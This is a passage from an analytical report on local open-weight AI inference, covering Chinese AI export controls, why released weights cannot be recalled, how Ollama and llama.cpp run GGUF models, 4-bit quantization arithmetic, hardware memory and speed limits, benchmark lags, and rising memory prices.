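Beijing could do more to reduce the supply than Washington could. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving language models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would need a licence, but the process would be simplified. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

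The draft treats weights more strictly than hosted services. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. According to that explanation, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without the developer needing an export licence, even if the model itself was subject to the controls. Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or deploys it on servers abroad. If licensing became slow or unpredictable, a Chinese laboratory would find it easier to sell access from its own data centres than to publish weights. Foreign use of Chinese AI could then keep growing while the supply of downloadable models for unmanaged compute shrank.

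For now, officials seem to be allowing releases. On 22 October the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. The ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But officials grant permission one release at a time, and they might withhold it if a model looked militarily useful or if relations with the United States worsened. This is probably the most serious threat to the first premise, because a single government could restrict nearly all the leading suppliers at once.

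### Why nobody can recall released weights

None of these threats would remove the models people have already downloaded, because a runtime can load the file without the developer's permission. The developer can delete its copy from Hugging Face, but this only stops new downloads from that page.

Popular models also have many publishers. By summer Hugging Face held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for local runtimes, and Alibaba's Qwen team had made only 54 of them. If the team deleted all its uploads, nearly all of these conversions would remain. Hugging Face could remove them, but not the copies on private disks, which anyone could upload elsewhere. LLaMA remained available in this way despite Meta's efforts to take it down in 2023.

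A developer who regrets a release has little legal recourse either. Apache 2.0 expressly makes its copyright licence irrevocable, so a company that has released a model under it can set stricter terms only for later models. A government could still ban the use of a particular model, but a ban, like a restrictive licence, would probably affect companies much more than home users.

### What old weights could sustain

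If all releases stopped tomorrow, the number of machines running local models could still rise for some time, because people keep using old models that work well enough. Interconnects found that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones in late 2025, although Meta no longer updated or supported them. Attention to a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to the spring report, but a model built into a working program can stay there for years. A company that sorts its incoming email with Llama 3.1 doesn't need to replace it when a better model appears.

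If new releases stopped, local models could still improve for a while. Developers could train existing weights further for particular tasks, or use Kimi K3 to teach smaller models. Better software and cheaper memory would let more people run the larger existing models. But these gains would become harder to find unless a group had enough money to train a competitive model from scratch. Someone who eventually had a computer with enough memory for Kimi K3 would be running the best model available for download in 2026, while hosted models would have kept improving.

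After a year without releases, the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December 2026 would grow to about fifteen months, and the small models that fit on a laptop would be further behind. This might not matter for tasks that a 2026 model already does well, but more users would turn to hosted services for programming, research and other work where they keep wanting better results. Unmanaged compute would then probably lose share even if the number of machines kept growing.

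## How local runtimes made running a model easy

Downloaded weights need a program to run them. In March 2023, running LLaMA at home meant compiling llama.cpp from source code and converting Meta's files by hand. By 2026, someone with an ordinary laptop could install Ollama, type one command and start chatting when the download finished. Premise 2 of the argument for growth, that software makes open-weight models easy to run, is therefore true for one person using a small model, but less true for a company that wants to offer a model to thousands of customers. An installed runtime is also weaker evidence of local inference than it used to be, because Ollama now offers models on its own servers through the same program.

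### What happens after one command

The command "ollama run qwen3:8b" runs a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. If the model isn't already on the disk, Ollama first downloads about 5 gigabytes from the company's library. The library usually supplies a version with roughly 4 bits per weight unless the user asks for another.

The runtime then reads the model's metadata, a set of labelled facts at the start of the file. According to a llama.cpp guide hosted by Mintlify, these include the model's architecture, its number of layers, the longest text it can handle and the type of tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The runtime needs these facts to choose the right code and estimate how much memory the model will take.

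Next it loads the weights. llama.cpp normally does this by memory mapping, where the operating system treats the file on disk as if it were already in memory and reads each part only when the program needs it. A second start is often much faster than the first because the operating system still has the file in memory.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so a runtime can divide the stack between different parts of a computer. Ollama puts the whole model on a single graphics card if it fits, and otherwise spreads it over all the cards in the machine. Any layers left over go into ordinary memory, where the main processor runs them more slowly. The user doesn't have to choose the split but can check it with a command, which might show 48% of the model on the processor and 52% on the graphics card.

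The runtime can now process the prompt. It runs many of the prompt's tokens through the layers at once and saves intermediate results for each, so it doesn't have to repeat this work for every new token. It then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token's results to the saved ones, which are called the KV cache. The cache grows with the conversation and can take up a lot of memory. Ollama can store it with 8 bits per number instead of 16, which halves its size and usually has no noticeable effect on quality. Using 4 bits halves the size again, but users may notice lower quality in long conversations.

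By default, Ollama limits the prompt and answer combined to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. This is enough for short questions but not for a long report or a coding agent that reads many files. Users can raise the limit if they know it exists.

Ollama also works as a small web server, so other programs on the machine can send it prompts. It accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so a developer whose program uses OpenAI's models can often switch it to a local one by changing a web address and the model's name. *8.9 Million AI Users* (Tunguz, 2026) mentions Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, among more than 65,000 applications and integrations that people use with Ollama. Tunguz's firm had just led a $65 million investment in Ollama. The shared format makes it easy for developers to try a local model, and just as easy to switch back.

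Ollama unloads a model five minutes after its last use, but the server keeps running. On Macs and Windows computers, it starts whenever the user logs in, unless the user turns this off. Many machines may therefore have a runtime on all day while doing almost no inference, which is one reason to count the machines separately from the inference they do.

### A whole model in one file

Developers usually build models with PyTorch, a programming library, and publish the weights and settings in separate files. llama.cpp uses the GGUF format, in which a single file contains everything a runtime needs to load the model. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification that comes with Debian Linux, describes the file's layout. The file begins with the letters GGUF, a version number, and the number of metadata entries and tensors, which are the grids of numbers that hold the model's weights.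 The metadata follows, then a list of each tensor's name, shape, number format and position, and finally the weights. Each tensor starts at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, normally 32. The specification lists compatibility with memory mapping among the format's aims.

GGUF replaced three earlier formats. The last of these stored a model's settings as a list of values without labels, so adding a new setting could break existing programs. GGUF labels each setting, so a runtime can ignore any it doesn't recognise. The main benefit for users is that they can copy a model to a memory stick and run it on a machine that has never been online.

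A GGUF file names the model's architecture but doesn't include the code for it. When a laboratory changes the architecture, someone has to add the new one to llama.cpp before anyone can run the model there. Large developers now sometimes help convert their models to GGUF. Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026) notes that official GGUF versions of Hy3, a 299-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, appeared within eleven days of its release.

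### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, far too few for all the weights in a model, so GGUF's 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. In Q4_0, the simplest of these formats, each block has 32 weights. An example with eight weights is enough to show the arithmetic.

In the example below, the weight furthest from zero is −0.80. The program divides 0.80 by 8 to get a scale of 0.10, divides every weight by the scale, and rounds the results to whole numbers between −8 and 7. It stores these numbers and the scale. To use the weights, the runtime multiplies each stored number by the scale.

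| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| −0.36 | −3.6 | −4 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.58 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| −0.14 | −1.4 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

The average error is about 0.024. If the second weight were −8.0 instead, the scale would be 1.0, and six of the other seven weights would become zero. The blocks are small so that an unusually large weight spoils the precision of only its own block.

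The scales take up space too. A full block needs 128 bits for its 32 weights and 16 for its scale, or 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore takes up about 7.3 gigabytes in this format, compared with 6.5 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits per weight.

Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. In tests the llama.cpp project published in 2023, the 4-bit format Q4_0 raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 5.91 to 6.16. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 5.39 in Q4_0, so it still predicted text better than the smaller model did at 16 bits, while using about half the memory. For someone with limited memory, a large model in 4 bits is therefore often a better choice than a small one in 16. But perplexity is an average, so it can hide greater harm to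 long calculations or programs, where one wrong token may ruin everything after it.

Later formats lose less information. Q4_K_M, a common choice, gives each block a second adjustable number besides the scale and keeps some of the most sensitive tensors at higher precision. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work with most of its weights in MXFP4, another block-based 4-bit format. GGUF also supports MXFP4, so home users get those weights at the precision OpenAI intended. Some developers compress models further, and one release from the summer of 2026 fits 27 billion parameters into 3.9 gigabytes by using about 1 bit for each.

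Anyone can do the conversion, because llama.cpp includes a program that turns a GGUF file into a Q4_K_M version with a single command. This helps explain why outsiders, not Alibaba, made nearly all the GGUF versions of Qwen.

### Runtimes for different users

llama.cpp itself suits people who are comfortable with a command line and want control over details such as how many layers go on the graphics card. It runs on a very wide range of hardware, and many other programs include it. Ollama hides most of those choices and appeals mainly to developers who want a model that their own software can call. LM Studio is a desktop application with a chat window and a searchable catalogue, so a user never needs to type a command. MLX is Apple's library for machine learning on its own chips, where the processor and the graphics unit share the same memory. Programmers can use it directly, and LM Studio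 can use it to run models on Macs.

vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, is for servers with many users. It groups requests so that each time the hardware reads the weights from memory, it can produce a token for every user in the group. Ollama, by contrast, handles one request per model at a time by default and makes up to 512 others wait. Clyburn (2026), in *The state of open source AI models in 2025*, accordingly recommends Ollama for simple deployments and vLLM for production. Clyburn was writing for Red Hat, which sells an inference product based on vLLM, but the division matches how the two programs work. vLLM users are mostly companies and research groups with their own or rented servers, so figures for desktop programs say little about them.

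Some people may run a model without choosing a runtime. Firefox's source code includes llama.cpp's code for handling GGUF files, according to Searchfox, a search tool for Mozilla's source code. A browser could bring local inference to far more people than a developer tool would, though the code doesn't show how many Firefox users run a model.

Choosing a model has become easier too. In June 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a filter that shows only the models that fit a particular graphics card, processor or Apple chip. Before that, a newcomer often had to work out a model's memory requirements or download a large file to find out whether it would fit.

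### llama.cpp finds a permanent home

Almost all of this software relied on a small team. Georgi Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, maintained both llama.cpp and ggml, the library that does its calculations, until the company joined Hugging Face in February 2026. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes, the two organisations want close to "single-click" integration between llama.cpp and Transformers, the Hugging Face library where most developers first publish a new model's code. If this works, new architectures could run on home computers on the day of release, without a volunteer having to rewrite them first.

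The merger's other main aim was better packaging for "casual users". Willison observed that Gerganov's team had mostly left this to Ollama and LM Studio, though it released a menu-bar app for Macs in 2025. He was optimistic about the merger because Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

The move makes the project less likely to run out of money or lose its few maintainers. It also puts the most widely used local runtime and the main source of models under one owner, which Nvidia agreed to buy six months later. Nvidia has little reason to improve llama.cpp on Apple's or AMD's chips, which compete with its own. But the code is open source, so if Nvidia neglected those chips, other programmers could continue the work in a separate version.

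### How many people use runtimes

The most dramatic figure for the growth of local runtimes is misleading. The AI Wire, summarising Hugging Face's summer report, reports that repositories "declaring the gguf library" increased by 464% over seven months, compared with 16% for Transformers. Other figures from Hugging Face show that this increase does not reflect growth in the number of GGUF models.

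Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the number of public GGUF models on the site at 176,000 in *Local AI is having its moment!*, a post from 10 May 2026. People had added about 5,100 a month from October to February and 9,200 a month in March and April. At those rates, the site must have had about 144,000 at the start of the year. Growth of 464% would have added nearly 670,000 by the end of July, but the site gained only about 530,000 models of all kinds over those seven months. The 464% probably reflects a change in how people, or their upload tools, label repositories. If uploads continued at April's rate, the true increase was about 40%.

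That is still fast, but it measures the supply of files ready to run, not the number of people running them. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised versions of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derived models on the site. Delangue also attributes some of the rise to automated conversion. One program can convert every new release into a dozen versions that hardly anyone downloads.

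Ollama publishes counts of people, but these also have problems. In July 2026 Tunguz wrote that more than 8.9 million developers used it and that the number was growing by nearly one million every week. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, reported about 10 million users a month in November. If Ollama had gained and kept a million users a week, it would have had about 28 million by then. Tunguz's summary of his post mentions a million new installs a week, which is easier to believe, because one developer may install the program on several machines and many people try it only once. If the July and November figures count the same thing, the number of users grew by about 12% in four months.

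Morgan, Ollama's chief executive, also wrote that these developers process trillions of tokens a day. Even two trillion would average 200,000 tokens a day for each monthly user, or about 150,000 words. Coding agents can easily process that much by rereading the same files, but most casual users could not. Morgan doesn't explain how the company counts tokens on machines whose prompts it says it cannot see, or how much of the total is local use rather than Ollama's cloud. He adds that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama on desktop computers, though a company may qualify if just one programmer has it on a laptop.

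#### Easy to try, harder to deploy

A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData gives better evidence of where the difficulty now lies. In May 2026 they questioned 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those who used open models had them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. These figures imply that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one, so wider use made up for much of the lower rate at which open models reached production.

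SlashData attributes the gap to the work of running models rather than to their quality. In Mozilla's breakdown of the obstacles, 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than those still using them to name operational problems.

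Production rates for closed models rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, while those for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that companies cannot solve the problem simply by spending more, but large companies could also prefer closed models for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Mozilla notes that closed providers include security and health-privacy certifications by default, which matter more to a large enterprise than to a start-up.

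The survey covers open models wherever they run, so it includes developers who pay a hosting company for access to DeepSeek. It leaves out everyone who isn't building an application. Still, the results suggest that runtimes have done much more to make it easy to get started than to keep a service running. That favours growth in the number of personal machines running models over growth in large private deployments, which could do far more work.

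### Private by default, but easy to expose

Ollama's default settings suit one person on one machine. They block connections from other computers, so the lack of a login does little harm until the owner wants to reach the model from somewhere else.

Setting an option called OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama accept connections on all of the machine's network addresses. Ordinary set-up guides recommend this. Drupal's *How to set up a provider* tells people who want to connect Ollama to a website to open Ollama's port in the firewall and then start Ollama at 0.0.0.0. On a home network, the router usually blocks connections from outside, so only other devices in the house can reach the model. On a rented server with a public address, the same setting can open the model to the whole internet.

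Docker can expose a model even when the owner believes a firewall is protecting it. Docker runs programs in containers, which have their own network, so the user has to connect a port on the machine to one in the container. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, points out that Ollama's own example does this with "-p 11434:11434", which by default makes the port reachable from other machines. Blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw's rules. In current versions of Docker, writing "-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434" instead makes the port reachable only from the same machine, but a user who copies the standard example sees no obvious sign that the port is exposed.

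Ollama's examples for web proxies and tunnelling services also forward requests without adding a login. A stranger who finds an open server can use its models, copy them, create more or download new ones to it. Internet scans find many such servers. Their owners may have wanted only to use the model from a phone or another office, and the software made remote access much easier to set up than to secure.

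### Cloud models in a local program

An older version of Ollama's FAQ says that conversation data never leaves the user's machine. The current version says this only about models that run locally, because Ollama now also sells access to its cloud models.

Ollama has a strong incentive to promote the cloud models. A person who uses the free program to run Qwen on a laptop pays the company nothing, and investors who have just put in $65 million will expect revenue. The cloud models also help users whose laptops can run only a small model, because they can use a much larger one without learning a new tool. Tunguz does 70% to 80% of his work with local models and sends complex tasks to Ollama's cloud. Complex tasks tend to use more tokens, so the local share of his tokens may well be lower. He is also an investor in the company, and nobody has shown that his habits are typical.

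The cloud models have spread. When the security company Rapid7 scanned open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, 79% listed at least one cloud model, according to Cornelißen. The scan did not show how many servers used them, because Rapid7 sent no prompts and could not tell whether the servers were signed in to an Ollama account, which cloud models require. Strangers had also left traces on more than half of the servers and may have added some of the models. If a server is signed in, strangers may be able to run cloud models on the owner's account.

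A company where every programmer has installed Ollama might therefore do all its inference in Ollama's data centres. Ollama puts "cloud" in the names of the models it runs there, so the company could separate local from cloud use in its own records.

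## What the hardware people own can run

An ordinary laptop can run a model that answers everyday questions fairly well, and a good gaming card can run one that scores about as well as the best hosted models of a year earlier. Premise 3 of the argument for growth, that people's own hardware can run open-weight models well enough to be useful, is therefore true for many tasks, but it is much weaker for long programming or research jobs. Home machines have become more useful largely because small models have improved, and further gains may depend even more on better small models now that memory is expensive and computer sales are falling.

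### How much memory a model needs

A machine needs memory for the model's weights and for the conversation. The weights take up this many gigabytes:

parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory cannot hold the 16-bit version, because the weights would leave nothing for other programs, but it has plenty of room for the 4-bit version. *ExecuGraph* (2026), a study of agents that write code, ran a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits entirely within the 6 gigabytes of memory on a laptop's graphics card.

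The conversation takes up memory in the KV cache. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation that fills Ollama's default limit of 4,096 tokens needs half a gigabyte, but one that fills the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens needs about 17 gigabytes, four times as much as the 4-bit weights. A laptop that handles short questions may therefore run out of memory when a coding agent reads a large project.

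In August 2025, Epoch AI used a similar calculation to find the largest model that fits on a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 for other software, which left room for about 27 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens for one answer, and Epoch AI estimated that the cache would then take up about 16 gigabytes, cutting the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

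These limits are probably somewhat low for newer models, many of which need a smaller cache. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single RTX 4090, but hardware limits prevented tests of larger models.

### How fast a model can answer

To produce each token, the chip has to read all the weights that the token uses. When a machine serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The highest possible speed, in tokens per second, is therefore:

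memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of gigabytes the chip can read from memory per second. The table below assumes a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, and a gaming card like the RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 1,000 gigabytes per second.

| Model | Weights | Read per token | Laptop limit | Gaming card limit |
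|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 16 GB | 16 GB | 6 tokens/s | 63 tokens/s |
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 4 GB | 25 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s |
| 35 billion parameters, 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 17.5 GB | 6 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active, 4 bits | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 67 tokens/s | 667 tokens/s |

Most people read at about 5 tokens per second, so 6 tokens per second is just fast enough for a chat but far too slow for a reasoning model. If the model generates 20,000 tokens before it answers, the user waits almost an hour at 6 tokens per second, 13 minutes at 25 and 80 seconds at 250.

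The last row describes a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. All the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones, so the model's memory use depends on its total number of parameters. The chip reads only the active parameters for each token, and their number determines the speed. This design suits machines with a lot of fairly slow memory, including many Macs. It also explains how *ExecuGraph* could run a 30-billion-parameter coding model with 3 billion active parameters on the same laptop, although most of the model's weights could not have fitted on the 6-gigabyte card.

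Real speeds are lower than these limits because the chip also reads the cache and does the arithmetic. The difference is greatest for mixture-of-experts models because they spend so little time reading weights. The formula also covers only the time spent writing the answer. Arithmetic usually limits how fast a chip processes the prompt, so a laptop may take a long time to start answering a long prompt.

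Measurements by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, fit the formula well. They ran the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro and on a Mac with Apple's M4 Max chip. The Mac has 9.1 times the phone's bandwidth and answered 10.5 times as fast, taking 3.5 seconds per question while the phone took 36.8. Halving the bits from 8 to 4 made the phone only 1.5 times as fast, although the formula would suggest a doubling. The study also gives a time for the phone at 16 bits, which is odd because the weights alone would fill its 8 gigabytes of memory.

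The formula can also be used to check advertised speeds. *Four weeks of open weights* lists Bonsai, the 27-billion-parameter model that its developer compressed to 3.9 gigabytes, as running at about 44 tokens per second on a laptop while keeping about 90% of the original's benchmark scores. At that speed the chip reads at least 170 gigabytes of weights per second, so the laptop was probably expensive.

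### How far home machines lag behind

Epoch AI's 2025 study also compared the best models that fit on a top gaming card with the best models anywhere. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores over time and measured the average time lag between the lines. The smaller models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, 7.3 months behind on a broader exam called MMLU-Pro and 6.3 months behind on a combined index. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

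Epoch AI's scores from 2026 allow a rough update. In February 2026 Alibaba released a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's record of the frontier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, so the smaller model was about eleven months behind. This is only one model, and the uncertainty in its score allows a lag of three to fourteen months. Epoch AI also appears to have tested a hosted version, and a 4-bit copy at home would probably do slightly worse. Still, the result gives no sign that the lag has shrunk since 2025.

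#### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Z.ai's GLM-5, released in the same month as that Qwen model, is at least seven times as large but scored 146.6, less than two points more. Small models may really have become almost as good as large ones, but their developers may also have tuned them more closely to the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that this was more likely with small open models.

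There is some evidence for the second explanation. In Epoch AI's comparison, the lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Open models also lag almost twice as far on benchmarks with private questions as on public ones. If this applies to the models that fit on a gaming card, their true lag is between one and two years. But *How far behind are open models?*, which reports the difference between private and public benchmarks, also notes that private tests can underrate open models. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

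Small models do much worse on some difficult agent tasks. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that involve reading and editing the weights of language models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 51.0. The best open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which would fit on a gaming card, scored 7.5, between the scores of the two smallest closed models in the test. Few people need an agent that edits weights, so the gap is probably smaller in most programming work. But this kind of task was also new, so developers had less chance to tune their models for it.

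Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ more in practice. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 7 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but the gap in defect rates was much larger when agents used the two models for a company's programming work. The company ran GLM-5.2 at 4-bit precision and had to adapt the agent software to it, so the model may not account for the whole difference. People who run models at home face both problems too.

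### What share of ordinary questions a local model can answer

A model can be a year behind and still be good enough for most of what people ask. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this by giving about a million questions to more than twenty local models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and the remainder came from two smaller sets of exam questions. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and counted a win or a tie as a success. For the other questions, the answer had to be correct.

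The table shows average scores across the four sets of questions. The memory figures come from the formula above and leave out the conversation.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 11 GB | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | hosted only | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | hosted only | 80.3% |

The result for gpt-oss-20b is probably the most important for premise 3. The model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and scored only 12 to 14 points below the best hosted models of autumn 2025. Qwen3-8B would run on far more computers but scored noticeably lower. Quantising models like it lowered their scores by about 2.5 points for each halving of the bits, so a 4-bit copy might score about 5 points less than a 16-bit one.

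The study's best-known figure, that local models can handle 88.7% of questions, is much less useful. A question counts as handled if any of the models succeeded, so a user could match that rate only by knowing in advance which model to ask. With so many models, some of the successes will be luck. If twenty models guessed independently on a question with ten possible answers, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

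The score on ChatGPT prompts is also doubtful. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model at the time, but it succeeded on 82% of the prompts and gpt-oss-120b on 89%. Either the prompts were too easy to separate the models, or the judge rated answers higher for a style that had little to do with quality. The reasoning problems have reference answers, so they are better evidence. The best local model in the comparison, gpt-oss-20b, scored 67% on them, and GPT-5 scored 83%.

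Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that the share of questions the best single local model could handle rose from 23% in 2023 to 49% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Accuracy per watt increased 5.3-fold, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. But the 2023 model ran on a professional graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and the 2025 model on a Mac with 128, so someone who kept the same computer would have seen less improvement.

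#### Agents at home

A later version of the study added two tests of agents, one with 165 general research tasks and one with 80 command-line tasks. The tests compared the 128-gigabyte Mac with a server that had eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The strongest model, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7% on the server. It completed only 14.2% of the research tasks on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the experiment a "sanity check" because it was small.

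Running the model at home therefore made little difference to its success rate, even though it had to be quantised to fit. However, the Mac took about eleven times as long. The delay may not matter if an agent can work overnight, but it does when a programmer is waiting. The low scores on the research tasks came mostly from the model and the agent software, since even running on eight data-centre chips raised them by only about 2 points.

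### Getting more out of each parameter

If small models keep improving, the same laptop will become more useful each year. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They define a model's capability density as:

effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

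To estimate this, they trained six small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions. They fitted one curve relating model size to prediction quality and another relating prediction quality to test scores. They could then estimate any other model's effective size by working backwards from its score. They did this for 29 open models on five benchmarks and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later version of the work, which covers February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

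At that rate, developers could match a given model with one-eleventh as many parameters after a year. A task that takes a 40-billion-parameter model and an RTX 5090 today would then need fewer than 4 billion parameters and could run on a phone. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk for AI engineers, Osman (2026) is slightly more cautious, forecasting that an RTX 5090 will run something as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and the card can hold about 40 billion, so the forecast implies that capability per parameter will double about every four months.

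The trend cannot continue for long at the smallest sizes. After three years, a model with about 56 million parameters would match a 2023 model with 70 billion, which is very hard to believe. The effective sizes also depend on benchmark scores, so the law may partly reflect how well developers have learned to tune for popular tests.

Developers don't seem to be able to compress a model's knowledge of facts that it cannot work out by reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested this with 1,400 questions about such facts, for example when an obscure journal was founded. If the densing law applied to them, newer models would answer more of the questions than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models, Li found no significant improvement over time. The number of correct answers depended mainly on the number of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters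 were a better predictor than active parameters.

A laptop model may therefore keep getting better at reasoning and following instructions, but it will know far fewer obscure facts than a large one. People will hardly notice this when rewriting emails, but someone who asks about a rare disease may get a wrong answer stated confidently, unless the software lets the model look things up. Searching the web makes up for much of this weakness, though it sends some information about the question to an outside company.

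### Why the biggest spenders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper AI does not necessarily let small users catch up. They describe two effects of using computing power more efficiently. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance. Everyone benefits from this, including the companies that already spend the most, so those companies stay ahead and usually discover new abilities first.

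Pilz and colleagues were writing about the cost of training. They point out that open weights let users avoid that cost. Running the model still takes hardware, though, and much the same reasoning applies. Better small models give a laptop abilities that once required a data centre. The techniques behind them also help companies build better large models for their data centres.

The largest companies are also increasing their spending, and much faster than home users can. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Anthropic benefits from such gains and is also roughly quadrupling its spending on computing each year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

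The best open models have outgrown the memory of home machines. In July 2024, the largest Llama 3.1 needed about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits. Two years later, Kimi K3 needed 1.4 terabytes, seven times as much. Over the same period, the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card grew only from 24 to 32 gigabytes. GLM-5.2 needs about 377 gigabytes, so it could fit on the largest Macs, which have had up to 512, but Kimi K3 would not fit even on a Dell workstation with 748 gigabytes.

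Pilz and colleagues also describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where a better model adds little once a cheap one gets close to the ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. Summarising a short email is probably close to its ceiling already, so a hosted model has little advantage except speed. Writing a large program is not close to its ceiling, and users will keep finding reasons to pay for the best model. The number of tasks a home machine can do may therefore grow quickly while its share of all AI work stays the same or falls, because people keep giving hosted models harder and longer jobs.

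### Memory prices and the machines people already have

The price of memory has risen sharply. According to Counterpoint's figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had revenue of nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This was 369% more than a year earlier, but they shipped only about 4% more memory, so the average price must have been about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier. That average includes specialised memory for data centres and may overstate the increase for home computers. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the price of an ordinary laptop chip more than doubled in a year.

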